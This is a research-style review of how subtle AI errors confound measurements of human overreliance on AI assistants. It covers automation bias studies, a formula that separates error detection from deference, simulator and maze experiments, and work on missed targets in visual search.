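# How hard-to-notice automation errors affect the measurement of overreliance on AI assistance

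## What overreliance means when an error may go unnoticed

Overreliance on AI means relying on an AI system more than is warranted. Researchers usually study it by giving people a task and an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong, then measuring how often people go along with the wrong answers. This rate rises when people defer too readily to the AI, but also when the wrong answers are harder to spot, even if people defer no more than before. Researchers cannot tell from the rate alone which caused the rise.

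Suppose Anna and Ben work for a small town, and each asks an AI assistant to draft a notice about the town's bridge. Both drafts say the bridge opened in 1932, but it opened in 1937. Anna remembers 1937, assumes the AI has better records than she does, and sends the notice out. Ben, who has never known the date, reads his draft for tone and spelling and sends it out too. An experimenter who looks only at the finished notices would record that both people accepted a wrong output. But to correct the date, Anna needed only a reason to trust her memory, while Ben would have had to look it up.

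Cases like Ben's are easy to find in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps for a user. It puts 152 of them in a category for errors that nobody notices before they affect later actions or other people. In one of these, a firm had used a tool chain built on the model GPT-4o, and an outside academic found the errors after publication. Because the taxonomy covers only failures, we cannot use this share to estimate how often people miss errors in ordinary work.

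### Automation bias and the usual measure

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios in highly computerised cockpits, and used the term for the errors people make when they take an automated cue as a shortcut and stop looking carefully for themselves. An earlier simulator study, recounted in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), shows the kind of event that worried these researchers. When an automated checklist gave the instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, three quarters of pilots did so, compared with one quarter of those who had a traditional checklist.

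This research distinguished two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation from an automated aid, as those pilots did and as Anna and Ben did. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a writer runs a draft through an AI proofreader, gets no warning about the date, and never looks at it again. An omission error always involves failing to notice a problem, but a person can make a commission error whether or not they noticed one. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, uses "commission error" both for people who follow an aid instead of checking it and for people who follow it despite contrary indications, so the term has been ambiguous between Ben's case and Anna's from early on.

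Skitka also tried to determine whether people who follow a false directive have failed to check their gauges or have checked and discounted them. In one experiment, students did a set of flight-simulation tasks with a monitoring aid that gave six false directives. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right, but on average they still followed 3.92 of the six. In a follow-up, 70 students read about an engine emergency in which the computer and the gauges disagreed, with the reliability of each stated. Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1, and the average was 0.01, which indicates almost no overall preference. When the students had both readings in front of them, they chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka took this as a sign that the people who had followed false directives in the simulator (commission errors)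 had mostly failed to check the gauges. That is a reasonable reading, though choosing on paper between two stated percentages is very different from flying a simulator.

More recent work has not settled on one explanation either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe growing evidence of automation bias when people use generative AI, though its size seems to vary by task, interface and accountability. They write that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

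Overreliance is usually measured as the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept, whether or not they could have noticed the error. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decision-making with AI advice and found that 13 reported an over-reliance figure based on agreement with incorrect advice. They object that the traditional approach to such figures does not account for whether users were able to identify the error. The definition behind the measure nevertheless remains standard. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes overreliance as accepting incorrect output or delegating a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate.

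### Splitting the acceptance rate into its parts

A little arithmetic pulls the two kinds of acceptance apart. Call the share of wrong outputs that users accept A. Then

A = (1 − D)u + Dr

where

- D is the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that users notice are wrong, which makes 1 − D the share that slips past them;
- u is *acceptance without noticing*, the share of unnoticed errors that users accept;
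- r is *deference after noticing*, the share of noticed errors that users accept anyway.

The first term covers Ben's case and the second covers Anna's. Usually u is close to 1, because a person who sees nothing wrong with an output has little reason to reject it. It can fall a bit below 1 by luck, as when Ben cuts the sentence about the opening date because the notice is too long. The formula also simplifies noticing to yes or no, though a reader can have a vague feeling that a date looks off.

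Suppose a group of users accepts every error they miss (u = 1) and one in ten of the errors they notice (r = 0.10). If they see 100 wrong outputs with subtle mistakes and notice 30, they accept the 70 they missed and 3 of the 30 they noticed, so A is 73%. If the same users see 100 wrong outputs with obvious mistakes and notice 90, they accept the 10 they missed and 9 of the 90 they noticed, so A is 19%. A is lower in the second case only because the mistakes were easier to notice, since the users were just as willing to overrule the AI when they noticed an error.

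| Group and errors | Noticed | Accepted without noticing | Accepted after noticing | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle errors, D = 0.30, r = 0.10 | 30 | 70 | 3 | 73% |
| Obvious errors, D = 0.90, r = 0.10 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 19% |
| Obvious errors, D = 0.90, r = 0.70 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 73% |

The bottom row shows a different group, who notice nearly all of the AI's errors but then defer to it seven times out of ten. Their acceptance rate, A, is also 73%, so a researcher who knew only A could not tell them from the first group, whose main trouble is not noticing the errors. The two groups would presumably need different remedies.

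Subtle errors also make the measure insensitive to deference. With D at 0.30 and u at 1, A cannot drop below 70% whatever people do about the errors they notice. If a training course halved deference after noticing an error, from 0.10 to 0.05, A would fall only from 73% to 71.5%, and a study of ordinary size would probably report that the course had no effect.

The same ambiguity affects results that look straightforward. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. On its own, the lower correction rate could mean that people saw the mistakes but chose not to fix them, which would be a rise in r, or that the prospect of extra work made them look less closely, which would be a fall in D.

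### Three definitions of overreliance

Whether Ben overrelied on the AI depends on what one takes the word to mean, and researchers use it in at least three ways.

The most common usage counts any acceptance of wrong output as overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the usual definition, together with delegating to a system when one should not. By this definition, Ben and Anna overrelied equally, and A measures overreliance directly. Anyone with an answer key can compute it, but doing so means judging people by how things turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it with the example of a person who is right 60% of the time on some task and gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person should take that advice,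 but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, taking it counts as overreliance under the outcome-graded definition. Since A is calculated only from cases where the AI is wrong, someone who sensibly accepts everything this AI produces would score 100%, the worst possible score.

Overreliance can also mean checking less than the situation warranted. Ibrahim and colleagues use a similar definition to classify reported AI incidents, counting those in which people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. *In Search of Verifiability* recommends a related standard, strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting advice is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. If overreliance means checking too little, an unnoticed error counts against Ben only if he should have checked. Whether he should have depends on how often the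 assistant gets dates wrong, how much a wrong date on a notice matters and how long it takes to look one up. If he made a reasonable check and still missed the error, he did not overrely. The definition also covers cases that A does not. Someone who forwards ten important drafts unread has checked too little even if all ten are correct. To apply this definition, someone has to decide how much checking was enough, and an answer key doesn't contain that information.

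The narrowest of the three covers only output that the user noticed, or could have noticed, was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues lean towards it in their example of a programmer who accepts insecure code despite having the information or expertise to act differently. Jovchevski and colleagues develop the idea for automation bias. They define *strong* automation bias as following the aid after attending to evidence against it, as Anna does, and *weak* automation bias as following the aid without consulting contrary evidence that was readily accessible. If no such evidence was accessible, there was no automation bias. Ben shows the weak form if the date 1937 is on a plaque outside his office, and neither form if the only record is in a closed archive. They count evidence as accessible if a person with the expertise appropriate to the role, making their best effort, could have recognised it as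 contradictory. They exclude information that is technically available but unreasonably hard to get.

As evidence that people sometimes see that a machine is wrong and follow it anyway, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI help. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, about 7%, the experts gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one from the AI. But the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence, so some may have been unsure of their own estimate and made a reasonable bet on the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is irrelevant, because trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's actual performance justifies. This seems right as an answer to whether the experts trusted the AI too much, but it does less to show that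 they had noticed an error. An expert can disagree with the AI without realising that it is mistaken, and r, as defined above, is about realising that.

Some researchers define reliance only for cases where the human and the AI disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human's own. Anna relied on the AI in this sense. Ben had no date of his own to compare with 1932, so the definition doesn't apply to him.

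### Why detection is not independent of reliance

People who trust an aid may check it less, and people who check less notice fewer errors. Some errors therefore go unnoticed because of reliance, so D depends on the people as well as the errors. Defining overreliance as r and correcting for D as a nuisance would leave out this effect of reliance.

*Error salience*, meaning how easily a given group of users can notice an error with the information they have, is therefore worth separating from the detection rate, D, which also depends on whether they looked. In Skitka's simulation experiment, a monitoring aid gave no alert for six of 100 events that called for a response. A second group of students did the same tasks without an aid, and the events looked identical on both groups' gauges. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six events on average, while students with it missed 2.44. The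 events were therefore easy to notice, but having the aid made students detect fewer of them.

Within the group that had the aid, those who believed that it made their responses more accurate also made more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors). This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but the analysis included only 39 students, and they filled in the questionnaire after the task. The influence could run the other way, because someone who never noticed the aid's mistakes would naturally think well of it afterwards. Drawing on earlier reviews, Romeo and Conti (2025) similarly report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that users often fail to examine output critically when they think a system is highly reliable, and that undue trust becomes more likely as verification gets harder. If that is so, salience and trust can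 lower D together.

How often people detect errors may also change within a single session. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants caught about 40% of silent defects, which are errors with no outward sign of trouble. They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correctly done task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, though eleven tasks from six participants is very little evidence. If larger studies find the same, the detection rate in an experiment will depend on where in the sequence the researchers put the errors.

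## Why people accept wrong AI output without noticing

People may accept a wrong AI output because they don't check it at all, or because they check it with too little attention to take in what they see or too little knowledge to recognise a conflict. They may also recognise the conflict and follow the AI anyway.

Ben's draft notice gave the wrong opening year for the bridge, and he never looked the date up. If he had opened the town's history page, he might still have skimmed past the correct year, 1937. Or the page might have given only the name of the mayor who cut the ribbon, which would have been enough for a local historian to spot the error, but not for Ben. Anna remembered the right year and noticed the conflict, but deferred to the AI. The notice ends up wrong in all of these cases, but only Anna's counts towards r, deference after noticing. The others lower the detection rate, D.

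### The life-support experiments

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments that recorded in unusual detail where people made mistakes. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor failed. An alarm then came on, and the participant had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and send the right repair order. Participants also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

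An automated aid proposed a diagnosis for each fault. Participants could check it against the system's own readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The software logged every click. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings a person needed to confirm or rule out each diagnosis, usually two to four, so they could tell whether someone who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to rule it out.

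In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on its faults. Fourteen of them then worked without the aid throughout, while the other 42 used one of three versions of it. The first version only diagnosed faults, the second also listed recommended actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The researchers told these 42 students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong.

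Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three versions. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. So the fault was not especially hard for people with this training when they had to diagnose it themselves.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped their checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The time students spent on each reading may help explain why some missed the error. Those who rejected the diagnosis spent longer per reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. The two groups had not differed in time per reading in those earlier blocks.

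Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the 11 students had looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. They doubted that the students had misunderstood the readings, since the training was thorough and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. But they accepted that the timings did not settle the question. A student could have seen the conflict and immediately dismissed it. And those who caught the error may have read more slowly because they had noticed it, which would tell us little about why the others didn't.

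### What the students could report afterwards

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked people what they had seen. This time 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. By comparing the answers with the click log, the researchers could sort the errors into three kinds: incomplete checking, complete checking without awareness, and discounting of contradictory information. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had defined these kinds.

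Eleven of the 88 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was actually much lower. The fourth had looked at two readings, according to the log, but could not recall a critical relation between them. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

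If this classification is correct, 77 students noticed the error and rejected the diagnosis, and one noticed it but overruled himself. That makes 78 of 88 who noticed, so D was 0.89, and 1 of those 78 who accepted the diagnosis anyway, so r was about 1%. If the questionnaire misclassified all four students who could not report the readings, and they had noticed the conflict and then forgotten it, r would be 5 in 82, or about 6%. Even then, more than half of the acceptances would come from students who hadn't finished checking, assuming that none of those six had spotted a problem in the readings they did open.

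Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of error is. A 95% confidence interval for one in 11 runs from below 1% to about 41%, and for four in 11 from about 11% to 69%. The mix also seems to vary. In the first experiment, most of those who followed the aid had checked everything, while in earlier studies with the same simulator, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. The second experiment can support the claim that looking without seeing happens. Four of the five students who had checked fully and still accepted the error could not recall all of the necessary readings, compared with only four of the 77 who caught it, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

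Memory is still an imperfect measure of what someone noticed. A student who spots a conflict has good reason to remember the numbers, but one who reads a low nitrogen flow and thinks nothing of it may forget it within seconds, then fill the gap with whatever the aid's diagnosis implied. The questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish failing to take in a number from failing to see why it mattered. In both cases, the student did not realise that the aid was wrong, which is what D is about.

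These four students are also hard to classify using Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias, because they consulted the contrary evidence without realizing what it meant. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence, so it matters whether we count these students, who had done what they were trained to do, as having checked.

### Attention as a common cause

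Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model attributes skipped checks and inattentive checks to the same process. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, automation leads people to withdraw attention from the job it is doing, to a degree that depends on the person, the situation and the automation. The withdrawal is visible when people stop opening the readings, but sometimes they keep opening them out of habit while thinking about something else, which in the simulator could easily have been the next carbon dioxide entry.

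Two feedback loops could lead people to check an automated aid less over time. Each correct diagnosis raises trust in the aid and makes checking seem less worthwhile, and if a skipped check has no bad consequence, the person will probably skip more. A failure of the aid has the opposite effect, which Manzey and colleagues expected to be much stronger.

They tested this in the second experiment by giving a random half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start as well as the critical one at the end. Only two of these 44 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 for whom it was the first. In the two groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and students who had not opened 92.0%. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid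 kept being right, but they went on checking almost everything.

Experiments provide good evidence that people check more after seeing an aid fail, but weaker evidence that they gradually check less as it keeps succeeding. Trust rose with successive correct diagnoses, but the share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly over the session. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. They also point out that the effects of repeated success may take months or years to develop outside a laboratory, so a few hours may be too short to see them.

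### Missing things in plain view

People often fail to notice things they are looking at, even when no automation is involved. Drivers who hit a cyclist often insist that they had looked at the right spot, and about half of the people who count ball passes in a well-known video fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that the normal processes of attention and object recognition produce all of these failures.

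Part of their account is that people take in less at a glance than they think. The eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second. If someone is searching a display of letters and about 17 are close enough to that spot to identify, they can process only 8 to 12 of them before their eyes move on, even at the highest rate anyone would propose, 40 to 50 letters a second.

People also abandon items before they have finished identifying them. In Wolfe and colleagues' model, evidence about an item builds up until there is enough to identify it, unless a timer runs out first. They base this on experiments where people searched for specific objects, such as one particular shoe, and whole categories, such as any fruit, at the same time. Recognising that a lemon is a fruit takes longer than recognising the shoe. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed the category targets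 at seven times the rate of the specific ones, though there was no reason to think they had looked at the category targets less often. Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to people settling into a pace that suited the quick items. Someone who reads an AI summary at a pace that suits spelling mistakes might pass over a wrong dosage in the same way, although these experiments did not involve reading.

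Looking for one thing also makes people less likely to notice others. Radiologists searching lung scans for small white nodules missed a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted, even though eye tracking showed that almost all of them had looked at or near it. Ben was reading for tone and spelling, so he was not checking dates.

People rarely know they have missed something, because a brief look leaves them with the impression that they saw everything there. This might help explain a finding from *Looks Fine to Me*, a study in which programmers reviewed code from an AI agent. In 43 tasks they handed in code that still had a silent defect, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

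It is less clear how widely this account applies. The figure 1932 in Ben's draft was visible, and he may well have read it, but he had nothing to compare it with. Wolfe and colleagues' closest example is proofreading, where anyone who can spell could recognize the error from the page alone, whereas many AI errors can be recognized only by comparing the output with something that isn't on the page. Researchers also disagree about how much the different kinds of miss have in common. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) responded to the single framework in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* by separating six kinds. Some researchers on road accidents have asked whether drivers saw the other vehicle and then forgot it, and the same doubt applies to the nitrogen readings.

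### Rare errors

Wolfe and colleagues describe another cause that seems especially relevant to AI assistants that are usually right. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. They demand more evidence before saying a target is present, and they give up sooner on a search that has found nothing. Wolfe and colleagues apply this to airport security, cancer screening, and typos, which make up a tiny fraction of the words in a paper.

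*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became rarer, people labeling data missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of its studies, they missed over half of the targets when only 10% of the items contained one. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in that condition. This makes sense if the majority decides, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a target, the majority usually will too.

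The targets in these studies were not AI errors, and the second life-support experiment suggests that the same effect may not occur with AI errors. Some students saw five consecutive correct diagnoses before the critical failure, and others saw 20. If rarity made errors easier to miss, the second group should have done worse. Among students with no early failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference was not significant, and with groups of 22 the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in acceptance after 20 correct diagnoses. Rarity is therefore only a plausible cause of missed errors in AI output, although it is a well-tested cause of misses in visual search and labelling.

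If it does apply, experiments will tend to overestimate D, because researchers have to include enough errors to count. In *Looks Fine to Me*, four of each participant's six tasks contained a defect. One participant said the first round's results had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. People who use an assistant that is right 99 times out of 100 have much less reason to be suspicious.

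### Not knowing what to check

The students in the life-support experiments had learned which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. People who check AI-written code or text usually have to work out for themselves what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* shows how often this goes wrong by tracing what 36 programmers did in 71 tasks where the agent's code had a silent defect. The code passed the supplied tests, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

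In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not either. But if a programmer entered a charge and an equal refund, the code would return a nonzero balance when the correct balance was zero.

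In six of the 71 tasks, the programmer relied only on the supplied tests. In 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks but failed to fix it in four of these. Two more defects disappeared in other ways. The table compares the cases that went wrong with those in the life-support experiments.

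| | Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1 | Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2 | *Looks Fine to Me* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted or left unfixed | 18 | 11 | 43 |
| Person never had all the evidence needed | 7 | 6 | 34 |
| Person had the evidence but did not grasp it | up to 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Person recognised the problem | unknown | 1 | 4 |

The bottom row combines two kinds of case. The student in experiment 2 knew of the contradiction and deferred to the aid, while the four cases in *Looks Fine to Me* were unsuccessful repairs, which don't show whether the programmers deferred. Otherwise, the main contrast is that the programmers mostly failed before they had seen any evidence of a defect. Only six of these failures involved no extra checking. In the rest, the programmers ran checks that could not have found the problem, so a researcher who counted checks would have rated them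 as diligent.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects (16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with resolving more defects. Programmers resolved 27.8% of defects in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions had fared. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

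People can miss errors even when their only task is to judge the output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers assessed AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both sets of judgments. Part of the gap may come from a general readiness to approve, since someone who approved every assertion would score 100% on the correct ones and 0% on the incorrect ones. But the programmers almost certainly did check the assertions, because that was the task. Presumably, many of them could not tell that an assertion was wrong, or could not tell without more effort than they were willing to spend.

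### What makes generated output hard to check

Researchers often say that people miss errors in AI output because language models write fluently. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out that models learn to produce likely text, so their training favours coherence and plausibility over truth. Clumsy prose or a muddled argument can warn readers that a human writer doesn't know the subject, but a language model can be wrong in clear, well-organised prose. It can also supply exact dates and neatly formatted references that make a false claim look researched.

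Oliveira and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several anonymous models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. This fits the idea that fluency hides errors, but the study did not test that idea, because the researchers changed the tasks and rating forms between rounds and did not vary the fluency of the answers. To test it, researchers would need to give some people a wrong answer in polished prose and others the same answer in clumsy prose, then compare how many noticed the error. Until someone does this, fluency remains a plausible cause of missed errors, as does convincing detail.

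Researchers have tested explanations as a form of added detail. Kaufman and Murali showed some assertions with a natural-language explanation of what they meant and found no overall benefit. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to reduce automation bias. An explanation from the same model may well repeat the original mistake.

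The available evidence on people goes against the common idea that they are worse at noticing what an AI has left out than what it has got wrong. (These omissions are gaps in the AI's output, whereas the omission errors of automation research are mistakes by the user.) *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors of both kinds in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual mistakes. However, noticing a gap requires knowing what ought to be there, which physicians generally do for patient messages. Readers who know less about the subject might do worse on omissions.

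Language models that check other models' work are worse at detecting missing content than added or altered content. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, reports how well such models could tell flawed notes from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a note contained added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. Human reviewers may not share this pattern.

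The effort of checking has better experimental support as an explanation. In the first life-support experiment, some diagnoses took two readings to verify, some took three or four, and the most complex also required the student to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest diagnoses, 93.1% for the middle group and 91.1% for the most complex. The drop for the most complex diagnoses was largest among students whose aid also carried out repairs, and most of the steps they skipped were interventions. The aid had diagnosed these faults correctly, so the figures show that people check less when checking is harder, but we can only infer that they would also miss more errors.

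The drop was small, but these students had clear instructions to check and could do most of the checking with a few clicks. Ordinary users may have to find a source, read unfamiliar code or call a colleague. In interviews that preceded the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, regular AI users said they checked less when they were in a hurry or little was at stake. The effort required may also lead people to choose easier checks that feel adequate, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent whether its code is correct. This would explain many of the 23 tasks in which programmers made only generic checks, though the experiment did not vary how much effort a good check required.

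## How error visibility changes trust and reliance

The visibility of an AI's errors affects reliance in two ways. A person who misses an error will usually accept it, and will learn nothing from it about how far to trust the assistant next time. For example, if Ben sends out a notice the assistant wrote without noticing that the date is wrong, he will go back to it for another notice next month as confident as before. To study either effect, researchers need a way to vary how visible errors are.

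### Setting salience in advance

Defining errors as subtle because most participants missed them is circular, since people then miss subtle errors by definition, whatever caused the misses. In Skitka's simulation, students with a monitoring aid missed far more events than students without one, although the events looked the same on everyone's gauges. A researcher who saw only the aided group might have called the events hard to notice and attributed an effect of the aid to the gauges.

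Chance can mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose a study has 20 equally visible errors, ten people see each one, and every person has a 50% chance of noticing any of them. By luck, more people will notice some errors than others. If the researcher sorts the errors by how many people noticed them and calls the bottom half "subtle" and the top half "obvious", the detection rates will be about 38% for the subtle half and 62% for the obvious half.

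To avoid this, researchers have to fix salience by something other than the misses they want to explain. They can pretest the material on other people, for example. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 90 students answer 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability without any AI. On average, 47% of answers were right, but the figure ran from 19% for one question to 88% for another. If an AI gives the wrong answer to the 19% question, it agrees with what four in five people already think, and hardly anyone will object. The same mistake on the 88% question contradicts most people's own answer. Jones and colleagues ran the pretest to check that their questions were suitably hard, but figures like these could also serve to rank errors by salience. (Statistical models of item difficulty do this more formally.)

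A pretest needs enough people to be useful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested their mazes on six crowdworkers and kept an easy maze only if all six solved it. A maze that one person in ten gets wrong would pass that test about half the time. Solving a maze also differs from spotting a mistake in someone else's solution. A pretest closer to the real task would show people the AI's wrong output and tell them to look for errors.

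Researchers can also vary the difficulty of the task, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. This is simple to do, but a harder task gives people a stronger reason to leave the work to the AI, as well as making errors harder to notice.

Researchers can also vary the size of the error, by making a single output more wrong or by making the AI wrong more often. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. In one video it threw away a reusable thermos flask instead, and 42% of the people who saw this said that the robot had succeeded. The researchers had not planned for this, which illustrates how difficult it is to know how visible an error is before people have seen it. They afterwards added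 two mistakes that were harder to misread, in which the robot threw away a stapler or put a marker pen in a mug.

Finally, researchers can keep the task and the error the same and change what the AI shows alongside its answer. This comes closest to varying only how noticeable the error is.

### Making the AI's mistake plainer

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran a series of maze experiments. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route to the exit went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main set of mazes without it. The researchers measured overreliance by the usual acceptance rate.

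In their third study, which used only the largest mazes, the researchers compared five ways of presenting the suggestion:

| What participants saw | People | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested exit only | 85 | No sign of the error |
| Written route ("left, up, right...") | 85 | The directions led through a wall |
| Highlighted route | 85 | The line crossed a wall |
| Incomplete route | 16 | The line stopped at the wall |
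| Salient route | 15 | The line turned blue after the wall |

People accepted wrong suggestions less often when the mistake was easier to see. Those who saw the incomplete route accepted fewer than those who saw only an exit or a written route, though the study found no clear difference between them and those who saw the ordinary highlighted route. Those who saw the line turn blue accepted no wrong suggestions.

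Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong. This fits the formula for the acceptance rate, A = (1 − D)u + Dr. If u is close to 1, A can be zero only if people noticed every error (D = 1) and never deferred after noticing (r = 0). The researchers did not ask participants what they had noticed, but with no acceptances, there are none to attribute to missed errors or to deference.

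However, the evidence for r = 0 is limited. Fifteen people saw about three wrong suggestions each. If one person in ten were inclined to defer to an AI they knew was wrong, a group of 15 would include no such person about a fifth of the time. The researchers did not preregister the study, and they call it exploratory and say that it needs more participants. They recruited only the two small groups for it and took the three groups of 85 from their earlier studies, so participants were not randomly assigned across all five groups.

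The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong. Participants had practised with feedback, so they could learn to recognise a bad suggestion from the line alone, without looking at the maze. This is fine for studying how people respond to errors they know about, but we learn little from it about explanations in practice, since a system that could mark its own mistakes could presumably correct them. A route through a wall also proves the AI wrong, whereas Anna had only her memory of 1937 to set against the assistant's 1932. People in her position may defer much more often.

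The second study in the series is less dramatic, but it has larger groups and a preregistered design. It compared the highlighted route with the written one. Both contained the same information, and anyone who followed either carefully would have run into the wall. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written route, on medium mazes as well as hard ones. The mazes and the AI's answers were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how hard the error was to find or how willing people were to look for it.

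Other results in the series show how closely those two are connected. In the first study, people who saw only a suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The bonus didn't change the mazes, so it most likely made people check more carefully, which would raise D without any change in salience. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain all of these results as a trade-off in which people check the AI when checking is worth the effort. On that view, more obvious errors reduce overreliance partly because they make checking easier.

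### Errors on easy and hard tasks

How people judge an error they notice may depend on how hard the task was. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported two experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they probably needed it most.

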